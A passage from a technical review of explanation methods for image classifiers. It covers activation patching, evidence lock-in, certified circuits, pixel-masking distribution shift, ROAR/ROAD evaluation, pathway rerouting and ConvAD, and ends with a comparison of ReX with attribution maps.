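2. Choose a patch, and copy its activations and those of its immediate neighbours from the photograph's run into the blank one, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through.
3. Let the network finish, and use the resulting class score as the patch's score.
4. Repeat for every patch. A rearrangement of the calculation handles all patches in a single pass without approximation.

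In the four-tile bus example, tile C produced "bus" only together with D. With CAAP, C's activations may already contain information from D, so C could get a high score by itself. CAAP stops copying activations before the last third of the network because patches there increasingly absorb information from the background and other objects. Copying from all layers gave worse maps in the experiments.

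CAAP's maps were compared with those of ten other methods on ImageNet, using four large transformers. One test hides pixels in order of their scores, and another reveals them in the same order on a blurred image. A good map makes the class score fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second, so a larger gap between the two average class scores is better. The table also shows how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the labelled object.

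| Network | Gap, CAAP | Gap, best rival | On the object, CAAP | On the object, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73% | 53% |
| CLIP | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41% | 45% |
| DeiT3 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 83% | 70% |

CAAP also came behind two rivals on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. The gap is the better evidence of faithfulness, since a faithful map need not highlight the object. But measuring the gap involves hiding and blurring pixels, which Izadi and colleagues criticise for producing images unlike those in training.

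### Cues that leave their place

How far does information move from where it entered? Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this for visual cues that a classifier relies on, such as the water behind a seabird. They prepared each picture in two versions, with and without the cue, and ran the classifier on both. At each layer in turn, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the cue-free run. If $z$ is the score for the originally predicted class, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

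$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{patched at layer } l)}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{cue-free})}.$$

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If patching the cue's position in an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, then $W_l = 0.9$, and the patch removes nearly the whole effect. If patching the same position in a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, then $W_l = 0.1$, and the effect now comes almost entirely from elsewhere in the network. Wang and Lu call a lasting drop in $W_l$ *evidence lock-in*.

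The experiments used two image datasets in which the background or a nearby object is correlated with the label, and two networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most cases, traces of the cue had begun to spread to other positions before lock-in.

The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to cues that were in the picture and that the experimenters erased from one place partway through the network. The classifiers do respond when given a new picture without the cue, since the study only includes pictures where removing the cue lowers the class score. Some lock-in is inevitable because a transformer usually reads the class from one global list of numbers, so the activations at individual patches no longer matter by the end. The informative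 finding is therefore how early the lock-in happens.

Wang and Lu's result casts doubt on Grad-CAM's assumption that positions deep in the network still match places in the photograph, because the last convolutional layer is well past the typical lock-in point. A map that highlights only the bird could therefore include an effect of the water that earlier layers carried to the bird's position. Wang and Lu did not test this on Grad-CAM maps, but anyone using such a map to rule out a background shortcut should also test the classifier on images with the background changed.

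They did test whether lock-in matters for correcting a classifier, and found that it does. They trained a small add-on to replace the activations at the cue's position with a cue-free reconstruction, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds on land. The best correction before lock-in beat the best one after it by 6 to 9 percentage points. For individual pictures, the best layer to correct came before lock-in 83% to 91% of the time, compared with roughly 60% if every layer were equally likely to be best.

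With a layer chosen separately for each picture, the add-on raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on the bird pictures and from 47.7% to 77.3% on the car pictures. The method needs an outline of the cue in every test image, so it can only correct for a shortcut that someone has already found.

### Finding a circuit

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. It usually explains a class rather than a single photograph. To find a circuit, researchers score the network's parts on example images, keep the highest-scoring parts and disable the rest. If the reduced network behaves as before, the circuit is something like a sufficient set, but of network parts instead of pixels.

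The scores can come from intervening on one connection at a time, or from gradients that estimate the results of such interventions with less computation. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to predict how well vision transformers will do on new kinds of images. Its supplement compares several discovery methods on ViT-B/16, using an error measure that is 0 if circuits of every size reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. On ImageNet, randomly chosen circuits had an error of 0.73. Intervening on each connection separately gave 0.36, and the gradient-based estimates gave 0.33 to 0.38. A method called Uniform Gradient Sampling did much better, with an error of 0.10.

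Exact single interventions may do poorly because, as in the bus example, disabling only one of two redundant connections changes little. Different methods found circuits of very different quality in the same network, so how much a circuit can be trusted depends on the method that found it.

### Certified Circuits

Circuits also depend on the example images. A circuit found from photographs of crocodiles on land may contain parts that respond to land. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to find the parts that don't depend on a particular choice of images. It can be wrapped around any discovery method. In the main experiments, the network was ResNet-101, and the candidates were 3,840 *channels* (feature maps) at the ends of its four main blocks. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, the procedure was:

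1. Take 50 photographs of the class.
2. Delete each photograph with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Run the discovery method on the remainder and note which channels it selects.
4. Do this 1,000 times.
5. Keep a channel if a statistical test shows that it is selected more than 95% of the time. Rule it out if it is rejected more than 95% of the time. Otherwise *abstain*, which also leaves the channel out of the circuit.

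The guarantee covers one edit to the set of 50 photographs, meaning that someone adds, removes or swaps one. Suppose a channel is selected in just over 95% of the samples, and someone swaps a photograph. In 60% of the samples that photograph was deleted anyway, so nothing changes there. Even if the channel is lost in all of the other 40%, it is still selected in more than 95 − 40 = 55%, which is a majority. After two swaps, only 0.6² = 36% of the samples are certain to be unaffected, and the majority is no longer safe. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the number of edits covered is

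$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor ,$$

which is 1 for $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state the guarantee more strongly, claiming that the certified circuit itself stays unchanged, but their proof only shows that the majority stays on the same side. Suppose a photograph prevents a channel from being selected in any sample that includes the photograph. Without it in the set, the channel is selected in every sample. Adding it lowers that to 60%, which is still a majority but far below the required 95%, so repeating the procedure would drop the channel from the circuit.

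Under either reading, the guarantee does not cover distribution shift, which replaces all the photographs. With 1,000 photographs per class, certificates covering 59 edits became practical, but that is only 6% of the set.

### How the certified circuits did on shifted images

To test a circuit, the experimenters set all channels outside it to zero and measured how often the reduced network still output the circuit's class. They used ImageNet photographs and four shifted collections. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, poses and weather, and the ImageNet-C images used here are blurred photographs. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The figures in brackets are the shares of channels kept.

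| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The paper's headline gain of 56% is the relative increase from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A after two thirds of the network was removed. Each crocodile circuit was tested only on images labelled "crocodile", so a network that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. Removing channels that support other classes can therefore raise the score without improving recognition. The circuit sizes were also the ones that performed best on each collection, and the ImageNet photographs used for testing were the same ones used to find the circuits. No ImageNet class is correct for ImageNet-O images,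 so the 98% score there can only measure agreement with an assigned label.

A more basic problem with these circuits as explanations is that they don't faithfully reproduce the full network's errors. The network gets 93% of the ImageNet-A photographs wrong, so a circuit that gets 94% right describes a different and perhaps better classifier. Certification may also remove features that the network uses. In the circuit for "digital watch", the abstained channels mostly responded to hands and wrists, and Anani and colleagues count their removal as a success. But if the network does use wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit omits information that someone checking for shortcuts needs.

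A circuit's accuracy on shifted images depends more on how its channels are ranked than on the certificate. The 94% came from ranking channels by relevance, a gradient-based score. Certified circuits reached 36% on ImageNet-A when channels were ranked by activation strength, and 28% with a third ranking, although all of these circuits carried the same guarantee. On ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two points.

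A separate experiment tested whether the same circuit is found when the example images come from a shifted dataset. It measured overlap as the number of channels in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random circuits that each contain a third of the channels would have an overlap of about 0.2. Certified circuits had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones across the shifts, and their overlap varied less between classes. The gains were largest on OOD-CV, which has only six of the classes, and on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, however, overlap varied widely between classes for both kinds of circuit, which makes sense because the images no longer show the class the circuit is supposed to recognise. The comparison used the circuit size at which certification had its largest advantage in accuracy, so it may overstate the benefit of certification.

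The same procedure has had a smaller effect on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Certified circuits raised its accuracy on the hardest set of altered prompts from 85% to 91% and made little or no difference on the others. These results are not evidence about image classifiers, which have different inputs and shortcuts.

### Activations that no image produces

Izadi and colleagues object to pixel masking because a patch on a blank background is unlike anything in training. Their own method has a similar problem with the network's activations. A patched run combines activations from a cow photograph with activations from a white rectangle, and probably no image would produce that combination. They acknowledge that the result "does not follow the standard activation distribution", but add that transformers seem to be robust to this.

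Suppose two filters both respond to fur, and their responses $a$ and $b$ are equal for every real photograph. A later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, which is zero for all of these photographs, so training never constrained the unit's effect on the class scores. Copying $a = 3$ from a cow photograph into a blank run where $b = 0$ makes the unit output 3, which may raise the score for "boat". The experiment measures this effect correctly, but the effect depends on a unit that is inactive for every real photograph. If the later layers used only the sum $a + b$, the same patch would be harmless, because an ordinary image with $a = b = 1.5$ gives the same sum.

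Izadi and colleagues varied the target image, using black, white, average-coloured, noisy and blurred-noise backgrounds, and their faithfulness scores hardly changed. So the results don't depend on which of these backgrounds is used, although every version still mixes a photograph with an empty image.

A better remedy is to choose more natural replacement values. The tests of certified circuits set two thirds of the channels to zero, which is very unnatural and could have affected the accuracies. *Inside-Out* replaces a disabled connection's signal with its average over the dataset. This is usually milder, but the average may be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a filter that outputs either 0 or 10. Wang and Lu take their replacement from the same scene without the cue, which keeps the new activations as close as possible to their surroundings.

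Even this leaves a contradiction in the later layers, where the bird's position still carries traces of water that the background's position no longer shows. Patching at the first layer avoids the contradiction because it amounts to swapping the pixels. Deeper interventions can reveal more that changing the image can't, but they are also more likely to put the network in a state that no real image would produce.

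## Does hiding pixels create a distribution shift of its own?

Hiding pixels has the same weakness as an unnatural intervention inside the network, because a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in training. If someone covers the grass with grey and the cow score falls, the classifier may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be responding to a large grey shape with sharp edges. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened. ReX, LIME, interventional Shapley methods and RISE all run the classifier on partly hidden photographs, so the problem affects both causal pixel sets and attribution maps.

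*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of each photograph's pixels were replaced with an average colour. New copies of the network, trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed, so most of the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures. Covering a single region is a milder change than scattering holes everywhere, so this is probably close to a worst case.

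*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that blacking out pixels pushes a classifier's outputs towards unrelated classes and hinders its use of the pixels still visible. The paper calls this distortion *missingness bias*. The bias made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

The result of a masking experiment is still a fact about the classifier $f$, for example that it outputs "ibex" for a handful of pixels on a grey background. But it is doubtful whether this shows that the same pixels produced "ibex" in the original photograph.

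### Pixel sets that miss the animal

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, took a photograph that the network EfficientNet-V2 classifies as an ibex, a wild goat, and computed minimal sufficient pixel sets with four different masking values. The network output "ibex" for all four sets, but none of them contained any part of the ibex. For a photograph of a platypus, ordinary masking also produced sets that kept the class "platypus" but contained no pixels of the animal.

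Such a set could reveal a real shortcut if the visible pixels show a background that usually appears with the animal. Or the masking colour and the outline of the visible area could be contributing to the classification. One can test the colour's effect by keeping the same pixels visible and changing the colour around them. If the classifier outputs "ibex" only with the colour used in the search, that colour is part of the cause.

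No single masking value solves the problem. On one of the three networks that Chanchal and colleagues tested, the lowest and highest pixel values worked about equally well for two collections of photographs, while zero worked best for a third collection.

They also compared the sets using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. Sets found with different masking values had overlaps between 0.56 and 0.78, so changing the colour usually changes a set less than the ibex example might suggest. Their overlap with sets from the masking-free method described below was much lower, at most 0.2 to 0.47. The masked sets may overlap because they contain real evidence for the class, or because the classifier responds similarly to all painted-over pictures.

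### Do classifiers cope with masked pictures anyway?

Defenders of masking reply that classifiers usually respond sensibly to masked images. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* concedes that virtually every altered picture ReX creates is out-of-distribution, but argues that the models tested still classify these pictures in a "sane" fashion, which suggests that they can handle them. The paper adds that ReX's pixel sets almost always lie inside or overlap the object as a person would outline it.

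The first argument is partly circular because ReX keeps only masks that return the original class, so the final set is certain to get a sensible-looking label. The overlap is better evidence because ReX's search never uses the outlines. But the average set covered from about 5% of the picture for some of the largest models to about 25% for the older Inception family, and a set of that size can easily touch a large object by chance. Overlap also measures how plausible a set looks more than how faithful it is.

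The reply is reasonable as a claim about typical pixel sets from recent models, but it may not hold for an individual set. Two of its three authors, Kelly and Chanchal, later published the ibex and platypus cases with Chockler. Whether the reply holds also depends on the network. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly when the hidden patches are deleted from their input.

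The defenders also suggest that the size of a pixel set indicates how well a model tolerates masked pictures. If so, size can't be used to measure how much evidence the model needs, because a large set could also mean that the model tolerates masking poorly. Someone could also deliberately mislead explanation methods by building a classifier that behaves differently on masked pictures.

### Scores for attribution maps have the same problem

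Researchers often judge attribution maps by the two tests used on CAAP. One hides pixels in order of their attribution scores, and the other reveals them in that order. The class probability averaged over each test gives the *deletion score*, where lower is better, and the *insertion score*, where higher is better.

Let $\phi$ be the probability of the predicted class and $x_{S \to R}$ the photograph with the pixels in $S$ replaced by those of a reference picture $R$, such as plain black. For a map $M$, write $\text{top}_q$ and $\text{bottom}_q$ for the fraction $q$ of pixels with the highest and lowest scores. Averaging over a list $Q$ of fractions gives

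$$\text{Ins}(M) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\phi\big(x_{\text{bottom}_q \to R}\big), \qquad \text{Del}(M) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\phi\big(x_{\text{top}_q \to R}\big).$$

The classifier recognises the four-tile bus from A alone or from C and D together. Both the insertion and deletion tests have three steps, with one, two or three tiles hidden. If a map ranks the tiles A, C, D, B, the classifier outputs "bus" at all three insertion steps and at one deletion step, so the map scores 1 and 1/3. The reverse ranking scores 1/3 and 1, which is worse on both tests.

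These numbers are based on the assumption that covering a tile only removes its content. With real networks, the two orders of removal can give contradictory results. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. Of the four versions of Integrated Gradients plotted, one smoothed version was the worst under one order and the best under the other.

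### Retraining the network after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further accuracy falls, the better the map was at finding informative pixels.

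The new network was trained on thousands of pictures with filled-in pixels, so these are no longer outside its training distribution. But retraining takes a lot of computation. To test 18 versions of attribution methods, Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in total. They found that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better at identifying important pixels than choosing pixels at random.

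But ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while an explanation concerns what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. Even if a map correctly picks out tile A, a new network trained without it can still learn to recognise the bus from C and D.

Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on generated data with 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label. They removed the other twelve first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy quickly collapsed, which made the twelve look important. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative four. Hooker and colleagues took this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a random disturbance, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate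 that disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The twelve were suppressors, like the watermark across the dog's face. The original model did depend on them, and ROAR did not detect this because a retrained model could be accurate without them.

### When the hole gives away the class

Rong and colleagues found another flaw in ROAR. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good map marks the object, ROAR paints over it, and a new network can get the answer from the position of the paint. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

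Let $C$ be the class, $M$ now the pattern of removed pixels and $x'$ the filled-in picture. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is the amount that the picture reveals about the class, and it breaks down as

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The test is meant to measure the first term, the information in the remaining pixels once the pattern is known. The second term is the information in the pattern itself. The third term can offset the second, but it is zero when the fill is easy to recognise, because the whole pattern is then visible in the picture.

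To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the patterns alone, without pixel values. The patterns came from attribution maps for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With patterns from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes it harder to see which pixels were hidden. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, it solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise.

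With this fill, the correlation between the two removal orders rose from about zero to roughly 0.6. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Scoring one method took 33 seconds without retraining, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Tests can agree with each other and still be wrong. Filling a large hidden area with the average of neighbouring pixels produces a smooth blur, which few photographs contain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, so a map's score may depend partly on how blurry the map is.

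### Keeping pixels instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of attribution maps' poor results on ROAR to negative attribution scores. Suppose that without its fur, a cow gets a raw score of 2 for "cow" and 0 for "yak", and that the fur adds 1 to "cow" and 3 to "yak" (invented numbers). Softmax, the formula classifiers usually use to convert raw scores into probabilities, then gives "cow" a probability of 0.88 without the fur and 0.50 with it. A correct map of the cow probability therefore gives the fur a negative attribution score, even though the fur is part of the cow and raises the raw cow score. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, so the fur stays in the images and the new network learns to recognise cows by it.

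Cai and colleagues reverse the procedure by keeping the highest-scoring pixels, hiding the rest and measuring how well a network classifies what is left. They also update the explained network instead of training a new one, and in the version that needs the least computation they adjust only its final layer. Updating the network keeps it closer to the original model and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, takes about a hundredth of the time.

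They judged the new test partly by whether Integrated Gradients beat simpler gradient methods, as theory led them to expect. That is a weak check, because such a test is meant to show whether the theory holds in practice. Still, the test did not always confirm the expectation, since Integrated Gradients did little better than random on the Swin transformer. One reason they suggest is that effects can cancel along the path from the baseline. For the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

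Cai and colleagues also object to ROAD's new fill because filling the holes from neighbouring pixels tests an Integrated Gradients map against something other than its own baseline, which is often black. But the network can easily recognise holes filled with black. Evaluators therefore have to choose between a fill that matches the map's baseline and one that looks natural. Retraining the network is one way to deal with the drawbacks of a matching fill.

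### The same output by another route

A network may classify a masked image correctly but reach that answer differently than it would for the full image. Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this *pathway rerouting* in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. To provoke it, they built EQO, a method that uses gradients to search directly for the masks with the highest insertion score.

They then tested whether that score depended on the features behind the original prediction. On the intact photograph, they switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off. The ratio

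$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

should be low if the masked pictures use the same features as the photograph. A value near 1 means that the masked pictures hardly need them.

In another test, the optimiser received an all-black picture and a target class. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion score | $\rho$ | Black pictures turned into the chosen class |
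|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.433 | not tested |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.382 | not tested |

EQO had by far the best insertion score, but it kept most of that score when the channels that mattered for the photograph were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels changed the scores by only about 0.5%, so the other methods' low ratios reflect which channels were lost, not how many. The black pictures contained no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have produced the class by the way it masked them.

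Zhang and McMillan's fix, ClipGrad, blocks any update during the search that would move an activation further from its value for the intact photograph. This removed nearly all of the rerouting, but also much of the insertion score.

So far, the evidence for severe rerouting comes from a method designed to exploit the score. Ordinary attribution methods had ratios between about 0.36 and 0.46 on the two main networks. One of them, Extremal Perturbation, also optimises a mask, so mask optimisation does not always cause rerouting. The comparison did not include ReX, which searches for masks that keep the class, though less aggressively than a gradient search. The same check would be worth running on its pixel sets.

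The ratio also doesn't always reveal the problem. One variant of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ratio of 0.424 on the network VGG16 but still got 95.2% of black pictures classified as the chosen class. On a vision transformer, a version of the ratio that hides patches instead of switching off channels gave EQO 0.453, slightly lower than the values for two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that switching channels off may also create unnatural internal states.

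### Painting in something plausible

An obvious way to avoid unnatural holes is to fill them with something that could have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, do this with a generative model that completes the picture from the visible pixels. For a hidden region $r$, they want the classifier's average output over plausible fillings:

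$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big],$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part of the picture and $c$ the class. This is the conditional reading of "only these pixels are visible" from the discussion of Shapley values. Their method, FIDO, learns for each pixel a probability of keeping it. It rewards a high class score after infilling and penalises keeping many pixels. One picture takes about a minute.

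Searching instead for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score produced more artifacts, probably because it is easy to find a change that favours one of the 999 other classes. Preserving a chosen class by accident is harder, which is an argument for using sufficient pixel sets rather than deletion tests. However, the ibex and EQO's black pictures show that it can still happen.

When the best generative model filled in the hidden pixels, a smaller share of the maps' marked pixels fell outside the box people had drawn around the object than with grey, blurred or noisy fills. Chang and colleagues treat marks outside the box as artifacts, though some may faithfully show what the classifier used.

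A more basic drawback of infilling is that a good generator, given a cow's body, is likely to paint the head back in. The classifier then loses no information, so the head may seem not to matter even if the classifier depended on it. The method measures whether the hidden pixels add anything to what the rest of the picture implies, not whether the classifier uses them. Chanchal and colleagues also object that the generator adds a second black box, as do critics of generated counterfactual images.

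### Switching off the hidden part of the network

The remaining remedies leave out the hidden pixels without replacing them. A vision transformer can process only the visible patches, which Jain and colleagues found substantially reduces missingness bias. This method can only remove whole patches, so it can't isolate a set of pixels finer than the patch grid.

A convolutional network requires a complete grid, so it needs a different solution. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) presents LayerMask, which carries the mask through every layer along with the image to imitate a network that runs on an irregularly shaped input. Chanchal and colleagues point out that a network modified in this way can give different outputs from the original even when nothing is hidden.

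Their own framework, Activation-Deactivation, switches off the activations that belong to the hidden region. The version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, needs no extra training:

1. Run the picture through a layer.
2. For each cell of the resulting grid, work out what share of its inputs was visible.
3. Mark the cell as visible if this share is greater than a threshold $\tau$, and as hidden otherwise.
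4. Set the hidden cells to zero before the next convolution, and also just before and after any step that changes the size of the grid.
5. Continue to the last layer and read off the class.

With ConvAD, the network's output is provably the same as the original's when no pixels are hidden. A search such as ReX's can use ConvAD instead of painting over pixels.

ConvAD replaces the masking colour with zeros inside the network. A zero is fairly natural after a ReLU, where it means that a filter did not activate, but a large area where no filter activates is much less natural.

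Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on ResNet-50, RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, with 150 photographs from each of three collections: ImageNet, a newer ImageNet test set and PASCAL-VOC. They computed pixel sets using rankings from ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, and compared ConvAD with LayerMask and with four masking values. They also varied how much of the original confidence a set had to retain, up to 90%.

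Their main measure was *robustness*, the share of 100 new backgrounds on which a pasted pixel set still gets its original class. They report that ConvAD's sets were on average 30–40% more robust than those of the other methods and transferred up to 22% better to another network. The robustness gain is the more convincing result, because a set that depends on one masking colour should fail when the colour changes. They interpret transfer as a sign that a set contains truly discriminative features, but networks trained on the same photographs can share a shortcut.

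The robustness test with plain coloured backgrounds is fairly easy to pass. The classifier gives all classes similar probabilities for a plain colour, so a small patch of ibex can be enough to decide the output. When the backgrounds were photographs of other classes, the classifier still output the original class in only about 20% of cases for ConvAD's pixel sets, even when the sets had to retain 90% of the original confidence. This is not always a fault in the explanation, since "ship" may be a good answer for a photograph of a ship with part of an ibex pasted in. But a set that is sufficient on an empty background is usually not sufficient in an ordinary scene, and Chockler and Halpern's stricter definition of an explanation requires sufficiency in ordinary scenes.

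ConvAD also *leaks* at the edge of the hidden area, where a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels and no threshold can separate their effects. The experiments used $\tau = 0$, which switches off a cell only if all its inputs are hidden. With 3 by 3 filters, the active area then grows by one ring of cells at each such layer. If the mask is made of many scattered pixels, nearly every filter covers both visible and hidden ones. A higher threshold would reduce the leak but switch off some of the evidence that should stay visible.

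ConvAD needs access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks, so it gives up one of ReX's main advantages. When a classifier's internals are unavailable, the practical safeguard is to test each pixel set on several backgrounds and distrust any set that produces the original class on only one of them.

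## Do causal explanations beat attribution maps when tested side by side?

The largest direct comparison comes from Chockler and colleagues, who built ReX. In June 2026, they published tests of ReX against eight attribution methods on ResNet50, and against seven of them on a vision transformer (ViT) and on ConvNeXt. They used photographs from four collections: ImageNet; VOC and ECSSD, which include hand-drawn outlines of the objects; and "Photobombing", which they made by adding black patches to ImageNet photographs.

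A pixel set and an attribution map can't be compared directly, so Chockler and colleagues converted each map into a pixel set. They applied ReX's last step to the map's pixel ranking, revealing pixels in ranked order on a masked image until the classifier output the original class again. They could then compare the size of the sufficient pixel set from each tool. They also computed insertion and deletion scores and divided them by the classifier's confidence in the full photograph. An insertion score above 1 means that the classifier was, on average, more confident about the partly revealed photograph than about the whole one.

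### ReX and eight attribution methods on ImageNet

The table shows the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from masked copies of the image, and GradientSHAP estimates them from gradients. NoiseTunnel runs Integrated Gradients on noisy copies of the image and combines the maps into a smoother one. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time.

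| Tool | Share of image in the pixel set | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

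ReX had the smallest sets and the best insertion score. Its set sizes also varied less between photographs, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points compared with 8.4 for Grad-CAM. ReX had the smallest sets on the other two networks too. On ConvNeXt, ReX needed 2.9% of the image and Grad-CAM 3.4%. On the transformer, ReX needed 16.9% and LIME, the next best, 22.5%.

### Where other tools did better

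On the transformer, LIME had a better insertion score than ReX for all four collections (0.73 versus 0.69 on ImageNet). On ConvNeXt, both LIME and Grad-CAM did slightly better than ReX for the Photobombing images.

ReX also scored lower than Grad-CAM and LIME on ECSSD when the measure was the share of the pixel set that lay inside the outlined object. On ResNet50 this share was 67% for Grad-CAM, 65% for LIME and 62% for ReX. On VOC, however, ReX scored 64% and no other tool scored more than 32%. Grad-CAM and LIME did only half as well on VOC as on ECSSD, while ReX did about equally well on both. The other two networks showed the same pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. Smaller objects in VOC could explain a drop, but they should have made the task harder for ReX too. Until somebody explains the difference, the large lead on VOC is weak evidence that ReX is better at finding objects.

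Causal explanations lost most clearly on deletion, where GradientSHAP had the best (lowest) score in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, and NoiseTunnel had the best score in the other.

### What does a low deletion score measure?

Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. If a photograph contains several sufficient sets, the classifier keeps its prediction until the last of them is broken, so even an excellent map can get a high (bad) deletion score. Their example is the starfish whose responsibility map had four peaks, which scored 0.97 on insertion and 0.32 on deletion. A bison photograph whose map had a single peak scored 0.10 on deletion. They add that a map gets a low deletion score on a picture like the starfish only if its ranking is close to random after the first sufficient set, because a random order breaks up all the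 remaining sets at once.

A small example shows that there is a real conflict between the two scores. Suppose that a classifier outputs "bus" if tiles A and B are both visible, or if C and D are. Reveal or hide the four tiles one at a time, and count the share of the three partly masked pictures that keep the class:

| Order of tiles | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2/3 | 2/3 |
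| A, C, B, D | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every possible order gives one of these two results, so no map can do well on both insertion and deletion. An order scores well on insertion if it completes a sufficient set early, such as {A, B}, and on deletion if it takes one tile from each pair early, such as {A, C}, which is a necessary set. When a photograph contains several sufficient sets, we should expect a tool that looks for them to lose on deletion even if it works correctly.

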